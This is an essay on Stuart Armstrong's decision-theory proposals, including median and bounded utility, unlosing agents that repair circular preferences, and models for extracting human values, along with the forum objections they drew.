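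His remedy, the penalty on very large standard deviations, should merge back into expected utility as extreme events become more common. His rough test for when to switch was whether the agent could still avoid money pumps just by looking out for them. He thought this dealt with all his examples.

The version he had given in October, in the discussion of his first post, was expected utility minus half the standard deviation. An agent following this rule would turn down a free 1% chance of 100 units, even though the ticket cannot leave it worse off. The ticket's mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 9.95, so it scores about −3.97, while having nothing scores 0. The agent would also refuse any other free prize whose probability is below 20%, whatever its size. If the penalty applied only to very large standard deviations, the agent would accept the small ticket but still refuse a free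 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ happy days. One could add a rule against refusing free gifts, but the agent might then accept the ticket for nothing and refuse it at a price of a millionth of a unit.

Bostrom's mugger makes an offer, but Yudkowsky's threatens a huge loss, and the penalty makes an agent more vulnerable to threats. Suppose refusing leaves a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of losing 10¹⁸ units, and paying removes that chance. An expected utility maximiser would pay up to 100 units. Refusing has a standard deviation of 10 billion units, so the penalised agent would pay up to about five billion. The aggregation theorem doesn't apply here, because it covers only lotteries with a positive mean.

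### Two replies from 2013

In 2013, Armstrong tried a different approach, treating the mugger as a player in a game. If an agent is known to pay, others will seek it out to exploit it, including any genuine "lords of the Matrix". He sorted these lords into three types. Foolish lords make their offer whatever they expect the agent to do, sadistic lords never offer a deal worth taking, and testing lords give better deals to agents committed to refusing. Committing to refuse does worse only with foolish lords, so it can be a good policy even for someone who accepts the expected utility calculation.

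This works only against muggers who respond to the agent's policy. Armstrong himself said that if the mugging came from a force of nature, such as a new theory of physics, the case for expected utility might be quite strong. One reader observed that nobody has to make the offer, because an agent can think up for itself the hypothesis that building a temple to a certain rock would bring happiness to 3↑↑↑3 people. A stranger's saying so adds almost no evidence.

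Another reader raised the deeper problem that, with unbounded utility, the sums that define expected utility may not converge. Armstrong pointed to his argument from earlier that year about puzzles with no best option. In one of these, a being offers an immortal agent as much utility as any number it names, and compensates the agent for any utility lost in naming it. Whatever number the agent names, a larger one would have been better. Bounding utility does not remove the difficulty, because the being could instead offer a utility of 1 − r for any positive r the agent chooses. Armstrong answered that real agents are finite machines that can name only finitely many numbers, so one of their actual options is best.

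The reader replied that the problem came from having infinitely many possible outcomes, not infinitely many choices. An agent with two options still cannot compare them if neither has an expected utility. Armstrong accepted that this was a reason to consider bounding utility.

### Median utility

Two years later Armstrong (2015), in *Median utility rather than mean?*, tried replacing the average with the median, the value that an outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. An agent would consider every policy it could follow for the rest of its life and pick the one with the highest median result. Ranking by medians satisfies completeness and transitivity but violates continuity and independence. Armstrong argued that this matters little when the agent makes only one choice, its policy, because a policy that let a trader money-pump the agent would almost certainly be inferior to one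 that did not. The commenter V_V objected that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory was already about single decisions.

For common choices the two methods converge, because the median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean. Suppose an agent who judges by the median can pay 30p for a 40% chance of £1. The median result of one deal is a loss of 30p, so the agent refuses, although the deal gains 10p on average. With a hundred independent deals, the median result is 40 wins and a profit of £10, so the agent accepts them all.

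The method also works in cases where the mean fails. The St Petersburg game with prizes in utility has an infinite mean but a small median. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, has no mean, but its median is at the center. The agent gives Pascal's mugger nothing unless it expects so many independent muggings that at least one mugger is more likely than not to keep his promise. If each has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of doing so, that takes about 7 × 10¹⁵ muggings. AlexMennen pointed out that nobody could afford this, since even a billion muggers at $5 each would cost $5 billion. If all the promises depend on the same improbable powers, the agent never pays. Unlike the standard deviation penalty, the median is also unaffected by threats that are improbable enough.

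The agent ignores ordinary dangers just as readily. *Median utility rather than mean?* uses the example of seat belts. If the lifetime chance of dying from not wearing one is below 50%, the median outcome is survival either way, so the agent never wears one. Armstrong called this ridiculous but blamed it on considering seat belts alone. People also choose whether to look before crossing the road, whether to smoke and whether to walk near the edges of tall buildings. Together these risks would be more likely than not to kill someone who took no precautions, so the agent takes most of the precautions. It still accepts a chance of death just under 50%. Armstrong then added injuries to the calculation. Light injuries are far more common than deaths, so he thought that keeping the total probability of light injury below 50% would force the risk of death very low.

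AlexMennen did not think this worked. Once an injury has put the agent in the worse half of its possible outcomes, nothing that happens next can change the median, so it has no reason to avoid dying as well. House insurance is also worth nothing to it, because losing a house falls in the worse half of outcomes even with the payout. Armstrong conceded that the median gives bad answers to isolated problems, but maintained that the answers improve as decisions accumulate, and suggested counting imagined decisions along with real ones. More decisions blur the line between the better and worse halves, but the agent still seems to undervalue insurance that pays out only in disasters. Another commenter, Lumifer, imagined a policy with one pony as its median outcome, where the other two possible outcomes were two ponies and the conversion of the universe into paperclips.

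A commenter called Houshalter proposed a compromise between the median and the mean. It averages n random outcomes, repeats this many times, and takes the median of the averages. With n = 1 this gives the median, and as n grows it approaches the mean. At n = 100 it roughly ignores outcomes with less than a 1% chance. Lumifer asked how anyone would choose n, and Houshalter's only criterion was how well the results matched the behaviour we want.

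### Bounded utility

The main alternative to all these proposals keeps every axiom and bounds utility. AlexMennen argued that people who refuse the mugger already have bounded utilities, and he offered a test that compares two gambles. The first gives a tiny chance p of a hell and otherwise a mildly better outcome. The second gives the same chance p of a heaven and otherwise a mildly worse outcome. If for some p no heaven and hell are extreme enough to make the second gamble at least as good as the first, utility is bounded. Armstrong was happy to bound utility, but said that doing so in order to avoid muggers itself violated independence. That seems wrong if the bound describes what the agent wanted all along, but fair if the agent adopts it only after hearing the mugger's offer.

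Bounded utility also solves the convergence problem, which is more serious than the mugging. Peter de Blanc, one of the readers who had questioned Armstrong's assumed utility function, proved a general result about this problem. Roughly, under the Occam-style prior that worried Yudkowsky, a hypothesis k binary digits long has a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ. If utility has no limit, there are infinitely many hypotheses in which the gain or loss is greater than 2ᵏ. Each one adds or subtracts more than 1 when expected utility is summed, so the sum never settles. This is true of keeping the wallet as well as handing it over, so expected utility gives no advice about which to do.

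*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* reports a related proof by the philosopher Vann McGee. Under reasonable assumptions about its beliefs, an agent with unbounded utility is vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss.

The commenter Irgy wanted to offset large payoffs with low probabilities instead, and proposed that the probability of a universe with the resources to affect n people should fall at least as fast as 1/n. A short program can write down 3↑↑↑3, but Irgy saw no reason why this would make a universe of that size more likely. Houshalter answered that a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 amounts to certainty, since no evidence could overturn it. He cited Yudkowsky's story of a physicist who finds a simple theory that fits the data perfectly but would allow unimaginable amounts of computing power. An agent with Irgy's prior has to reject the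 theory, however good the data, because that much computing power could simulate too many people.

The ceiling has its own cost, which is easiest to see with a formula. Let the utility of saving N lives be

u(N) = 1 − exp(−N/N₀),

where N₀ sets the scale at which the value of extra lives tails off. When N is much smaller than N₀, this is very close to N/N₀, so twice as many lives are worth twice as much. Set N₀ at a trillion. A 10⁻¹⁶ chance of saving any number of people, however large, is then worth at most a ten-thousandth of one life, and the mugger leaves empty-handed.

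But saving 20 trillion people instead of 10 trillion adds only about 0.000045 to utility, as much as saving the first 45 million. Kaj Sotala, whose questions had prompted Armstrong's post on medians, objected to bounded utility because he thought we want value to be linear in human lives. He preferred to ignore small enough probabilities, as most people do in practice, though Ryan Carey had told him that this seemed ad hoc. Using the median or penalizing standard deviation does make saving 20 trillion lives for certain twice as valuable as saving 10 trillion, but it violates independence. With bounded utility, raising N₀ eases the problem with large populations but makes the agent easier to mug. At N₀ = 10¹⁸, a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of saving enough people can be worth as much as saving 100 for certain.

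## Agents that repair their preferences, and the later work on human values

Bounded utility, the median and the standard deviation penalty all set an agent's decision rule before its first choice. In July 2014 Armstrong proposed an "unlosing agent", which starts with inconsistent preferences and repairs them only when they are about to make it lose something for nothing.

Armstrong began with a result from von Neumann and Morgenstern that he thought was often misread. If an agent does not lose pointlessly, he wrote, it decides as if it had a utility function. A pointless loss brings no benefit and no chance of one. The agent need not consult such a function, or know of one when it starts. The misreading, in his view, is that an agent without a utility function will lose pointlessly.

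Yudkowsky illustrated circular preferences with someone who prefers Oakland to San Francisco, San Jose to Oakland, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so spends a lot of money on taxis. The usual solution is to decide how good each city is and drive to the best one. Armstrong's traveller instead starts in San Francisco, drives to Oakland and then to San Jose, is tempted to return to San Francisco, realises that this is stupid and stays there in San Jose. A smarter traveller notices the circle at the start and never leaves San Francisco.

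It seems ridiculous for someone's choice of city to depend on where they began, but Armstrong replied that the utility function is just as arbitrary. Nothing in a circle of preferences shows where to break it, so a person who ranks the three cities must also rely on something else, such as their mood that day.

### How an unlosing agent chooses

Some readers doubted that such an agent could exist, so Armstrong (2014), in *Model of unlosing agents*, gave an existence proof. The agent keeps a record D of its past decisions and a set U of all the utility functions that would have led to those same decisions. It also has a relation P, which says which outcomes it considers better than which. P can be circular, incomplete or in breach of independence. When a new decision comes up, the agent does the following:

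1. It keeps only the options that at least one function in U would choose. There is always such an option, because U is not empty.
2. From these it picks the option that conflicts least with P.
3. It adds the choice to D, removes from U every function that would have chosen differently, and adjusts P to match.

U never becomes empty, and the agent has so far behaved exactly like a maximiser of any function still in U.

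To apply the procedure to the three cities, we can ignore fares and ties and suppose that the traveller considers one ride at a time. There are six possible rankings of the cities. Leaving San Francisco for Oakland eliminates the three that put San Francisco above Oakland. Leaving Oakland for San Jose eliminates two more, so the only one left ranks San Jose first, Oakland second and San Francisco last. P still favours a ride to San Francisco, but the remaining ranking does not, so the traveller stays in San Jose.

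The proof depends heavily on which functions are in U at the beginning. If U contains every conceivable utility function, some will value taxi rides, and the traveller can go round in circles forever without emptying U. Armstrong wanted to leave out "really stupid utilities", such as a fondness for losing money to people called Rob at a precise time on alternate Wednesdays if the stock market is up. He treated this as an implementation detail. But the agent is safe only from losses that every function in the initial U counts as losses, so whoever sets up U has already decided what a pointless loss is. One reader similarly objected that the traveller might enjoy the taxi rides and have no better use for the money.

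Each decision shrinks U, and an unlosing agent that faces enough varied choices comes to resemble an expected utility maximiser. Armstrong described the maximiser as an unlosing agent that has already chosen between every possible pair of lotteries. He therefore thought that choosing between the two designs was a practical matter.

The maximiser is faster and needs less memory because it does not have to review its past decisions. It is easier to predict if its utility function is easy to understand, and probably also over very long periods. If the function is hard to understand, the unlosing agent may be more predictable. Armstrong also expected small changes to an unlosing agent to produce smaller changes in its decisions. He thought this agent was better suited to moral uncertainty, although its final morality would depend more on what happened to it.

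Anyone trying to formalise human preferences can do the work at the start, by devising the perfect utility function, or later, by giving an agent a collection of flawed preferences to update. The second approach looks better the more complicated the perfect function would be. Armstrong guessed that philosophers and mathematicians would prefer the first approach and engineers the second.

### Expecting to be mugged

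An agent can also adjust its preferences to the decisions it expects, and Armstrong applied this "forward-thinking" version to Yudkowsky's mugger, who demands five dollars and threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Suppose the agent thinks the threat more probable than 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3. If it were to face 3↑↑↑↑3 such threats, all independent, it would have to pay every time, by Armstrong's aggregation argument. If it is sure it will face only a few thousand, it can refuse them all. If it sees a significant risk of being mugged repeatedly, it decides to pay.

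He thought the same approach could help with other puzzles, including Yudkowsky's question of whether it is worse to torture one person for fifty years or to put a speck of dust in the eye of each of 3↑↑↑3 people. The answer to such puzzles is often clear in a universe with many independent choices of the same kind, and the argument extends that answer to universes with only one such choice. But a forward-thinking agent can decide differently in the two kinds of universe.

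A reader objected that anyone rich enough to pay five dollars 3↑↑↑↑3 times would hardly notice the loss of five dollars, and might as well pay even if there were only one mugger.

Armstrong's own translation of the idea into standard terms has a worse problem. He described the agent as an expected utility maximiser whose utility is unbounded in universes with a high risk of 3↑↑↑↑3 or more muggings, and bounded in the rest. That utility function is unbounded overall, so unless the agent is certain that it does not live in a universe of the first kind, it has the same convergence problem as any other agent with unbounded utility.

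### Two objections and a larger doubt

The commenter AlexMennen argued that an agent that might end up with either of two utility functions is not an expected utility maximiser. Suppose one function, u, ranks outcome X above Y, while the other, v, ranks Y above X. In one situation the agent chooses between X and Y. In another it chooses between an even chance of X or Z and an even chance of Y or Z. If it would end up with u in the first situation and v in the second, it picks X in the first and the even chance of Y or Z in the second, which violates independence.

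Armstrong compared this to an AI that takes its values from its programmer. It values cake if the programmer says "cake" and death if the programmer says "death". One can describe this AI as having two possible utility functions, or as having a single function that distinguishes between universes that differ only in what the programmer said. The second description also fits an unlosing agent, with the agent's own history in place of the programmer's words. Counting that history as part of the outcome makes the agent consistent with the independence axiom, just as counting regret does for the Allais preferences.

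AlexMennen added that an agent with circular preferences would pick A over B, B over C or C over A, depending on which choice it faced first, and that this "still seems pretty bad" even if nobody could lead it through the whole cycle. Armstrong asked what the axioms were for if the agent was already safe from exploitation. He saw no reason to apply them to decisions an agent never actually faces. For example, an agent that knows two outcomes are impossible has no reason to develop a preference between them. This is a fair answer to AlexMennen's example, because if both choices came up in one lifetime, picking X in the first would remove v from U, and the violation could not occur.

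A commenter called Unnamed found a case in which the agent loses money in a single lifetime. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by at least a dollar's worth. There are three options:

- **Option 1.** A random draw gives the agent A, B or C.
- **Option 2.** The same draw takes place, and the agent then gets two chances to pay $1 to switch to the outcome it prefers to the one it has.
- **Option 3.** The agent pays $2 and then gets A, B or C at random.

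Under option 2, an agent that draws A pays to switch to C and pays again to switch to B. If it draws B it ends up with C, and if it draws C it ends up with A. Each outcome still has a one in three chance, and the agent is $2 poorer, exactly as in option 3. The rule against pointless losses doesn't apply, because two switches cannot complete a circle of three. An expected utility maximiser would do at least as well under option 2 as under option 1, since it could decline to switch.

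Armstrong replied that the agent would choose option 1 over option 3 if it had to pick between them, because keeping the $2 is better under every ranking still in U. He accepted that some ways of breaking a circle are better than others, and called the example a good argument for breaking circles early. AlexMennen answered that the agent had still taken one lottery when a strictly better one was available, and that an agent that broke its circles at the beginning would satisfy the axioms. That is right for A, B and C. The agent must rank them before the draw to avoid the loss, although the design was supposed to let it postpone ranking them. It can still postpone ranking the options in choices it does not foresee.

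Wei Dai objected to the aim itself. He wrote that rationality should be about winning, that an agent wins by finding the right utility function and maximising it, and that putting consistency with past choices first is unlikely to lead there. Armstrong replied that we don't know the right utility function but still have to make decisions until we do, and that the first AIs may be in the same position. An unlosing agent could at least avoid exploitation in the meantime.

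Wei Dai doubted that the agent would ever switch to a better utility function, by which he meant the one given by coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). CEV is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The unlosing procedure would arrive at the same utility function as CEV only by coincidence. Armstrong replied that CEV also depends on many earlier decisions, such as how to resolve conflicts among one person's preferences, and suggested that the unlosing procedure might make some of them. But he conceded that a strict version of the procedure might lock in early choices, and said he was more interested in a "mainly unlosing" agent.

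### Reading preferences from choices

Armstrong had already tried the front-loaded approach in 2011, in *CEV-inspired models*. He thought discussion of CEV suffered from a lack of explicit models, and that even a bad one would help. His model begins with what each person chooses, or would choose in hypothetical situations. Where the choices violate transitivity or independence, the AI asks the person how to resolve the problem and, if necessary, offers a selection of repaired preferences. Armstrong openly skipped the remaining technical difficulties and assumed that everyone would then have a utility function.

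The AI then scales each function so that 1 is the expected utility the person would get if the AI did exactly what they wanted and 0 is what they would get if it worked completely against them. Finally, it adds the functions together.

This scale gives a lot of influence to extreme outcomes that will never happen. One commenter imagined that Alice and Bob both like cookies, but Bob hates whippings. Suppose the cookies are worth 1 to each of them and a whipping is worth −9 to Bob. Alice's scale runs from 0 to 1 and Bob's from −9 to 1, so after rescaling the cookies are worth 1 to Alice and only 0.1 to Bob. Alice gets them, although nobody was going to whip Bob. Armstrong suggested setting the scale using only Pareto-optimal outcomes, where no one could be better off without someone else being worse off.

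The model's first step has a deeper flaw, which Armstrong and Sören Mindermann described in a 2018 paper on Occam's razor. They treated a person's behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions, including all of their biases). An observer sees only the actions, which many different pairs of reward and planner could produce. For example, the same actions could come from a perfectly rational person who wants to act that way, a perfectly irrational person who wants the opposite, or a person who wants nothing and acts on reflex.

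Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the silly ones, because they are among the simplest. Once an observer has described a person's behaviour, adding that the person wants to behave that way makes the description only slightly longer. A realistic account, which describes human values and human biases separately, is likely to be longer. To learn what somebody wants, an AI therefore needs assumptions that it cannot get from observing behaviour, however much it observes.

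Someone with the Allais preferences, for example, may be making a mistake, may care about the shape of the whole lottery, or may want to avoid regret. A trader can exploit the preferences without knowing which of these is true, but an AI meant to help the person needs to know, because it should correct the preferences if they are a mistake and respect them if they reflect what the person wants.

### The pressure to become a maximiser

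Armstrong later used money pumps to explain why anyone should turn messy human preferences into a utility function. In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, posted in March 2015, he put forward as "almost a theorem" the claim that, under a long list of conditions, an expected utility maximiser has no reason to change its own preferences, while any other agent is under pressure to turn itself into the equivalent of one because of the losses that money pumps cause. The post links to *Money pumping* for the theorems.

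The pressure is stronger the more often such losses threaten, so an agent that makes a single decision faces none, while one that makes trillions of related decisions faces a lot. Armstrong described two ideal responses. The agent can repair its preferences as it goes, like the unlosing agent, or it can make one "ultra choice" at the start among all the decision procedures it could follow. Real agents cannot remember or foresee everything, so they will do something in between, and different limits on memory or computing power will lead them to different stable preferences.

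This complicates Armstrong's own remedy for Pascal's mugging. He noted that some unstable preferences resist muggings better than standard maximisation does, and asked whether they would keep this advantage once they became stable. One of his first, discouraging findings was that an agent that starts with a utility function u and a quasi-expected utility rule may become a true expected utility maximiser, but the function it then maximises may not be u.

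Armstrong also found agents that escape the pressure. *Agents that don’t become maximisers* describes an agent that wants its expected utility to fall within a certain range, such as 4 to 6. It has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10. Chance will remove one of them, and the agent must plan which of the remaining two to take in each case. If it plans to take 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, its expected utility is (0 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5, which is within the range. Reversing all three preferences also gives 5. Any plan that follows a consistent ranking differs from one of these two circular plans in a single choice, which changes the average by 5/3 or 10/3 and takes it out of the range.

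So this agent has a positive reason to be intransitive. Armstrong said in the comments that it was highly unstable and would usually turn itself into something else very fast, but it need not become a maximiser. The pressure argument depends on the agent always wanting more of something, and for this agent a higher expected utility can be as bad as a lower one. Thornley's rule for agents with incomplete preferences is another exception, since an agent that follows it avoids pointless losses without completing its preferences.

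### Building a function that is good enough

In *A theory of human values*, posted in March 2019, Armstrong wrote that utility functions are not intrinsically good, but that events are likely to push anyone who is not an expected utility maximiser into becoming one. He therefore thought it much better to start with an adequate utility function than to let preferences drift until they happen to become stable. In 2014 he had treated the accidents of an agent's history as no more arbitrary than a designer's decisions. He now favoured design because a designer can try to rule out terrible results.

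In his June 2019 research agenda, Armstrong gave the same reason and linked to both the money pump theorems and the existence proof for unlosing agents. To answer the problem that he and Mindermann had found, he looked for preferences inside people's heads rather than in their behaviour. Someone who thinks "I wish I was rich" is comparing two imagined situations that differ in one respect. Armstrong defined such comparisons as the raw material of human preferences, and acknowledged that this was an assumption he had chosen to make.

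An AI would collect these fragments, partly by asking short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change the person's mind. It would then extend them to new situations, weight them by their strength and combine them. People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, and these would raise or lower the weights. The AI would add most fragments together, but addition allows a large gain in one preference to make up for the complete loss of another. For preferences about the sort of person one is, Armstrong instead suggested a smoothed minimum, which stays close to the value of the least satisfied preference.

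The agenda also gives less weight to what people say about extreme cases, such as heaven and hell or a world in which plants are conscious, because ordinary concepts may break down there. In March Armstrong had also observed that people do not feel that a trillion cubed people are a trillion times better than a trillion squared, and argued that they can consistently keep this attitude when deciding whether to create new beings. A utility function that respected this attitude would level off at very large numbers. For at least some people, then, the synthesis might produce something like bounded utility without anyone adopting it to avoid Pascal's mugging.

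Wei Dai thought the plan was dangerous. He argued that many people have terrible views about what their values should be, and that if there are moral truths, locking in everyone's values before we know how to do philosophy properly could lose most of the future's potential value. Armstrong was willing to give less weight to such views, but he doubted that there was a single correct answer and aimed only for an acceptable one. He also predicted that when an AI announced "this is what you really prefer", almost everyone would say no. He still gave the agenda at least a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI, and a 95% chance of producing some ideas very useful to other approaches.

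Armstrong returned to money pumps in April 2021, this time as a hidden danger, in *If you don't design for extrapolation, you'll extrapolate*, where he asked how an AI that behaves well in familiar environments will behave in very different ones. He thought many people consider a maximiser more dangerous than a satisficer, an agent that settles for any result that is good enough, only because we understand how a maximiser fails. In his view, a satisficer's goals constrain it so loosely that even a weak pressure can take over its behaviour. One such pressure he listed was self-modification to avoid money pumps. A maximiser has strong goals of its own that counteract these pressures.

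His best candidate for a safe AI was therefore an expected utility maximiser whose concepts correspond to the right things in the world and whose values extend sensibly to new situations. He discussed the second requirement in a 2022 interview on episode 18 of AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research. For example, an AI might have to decide what "mass" means once it learns about special relativity, or whether a new combination of sausage and bread is still a hot dog.
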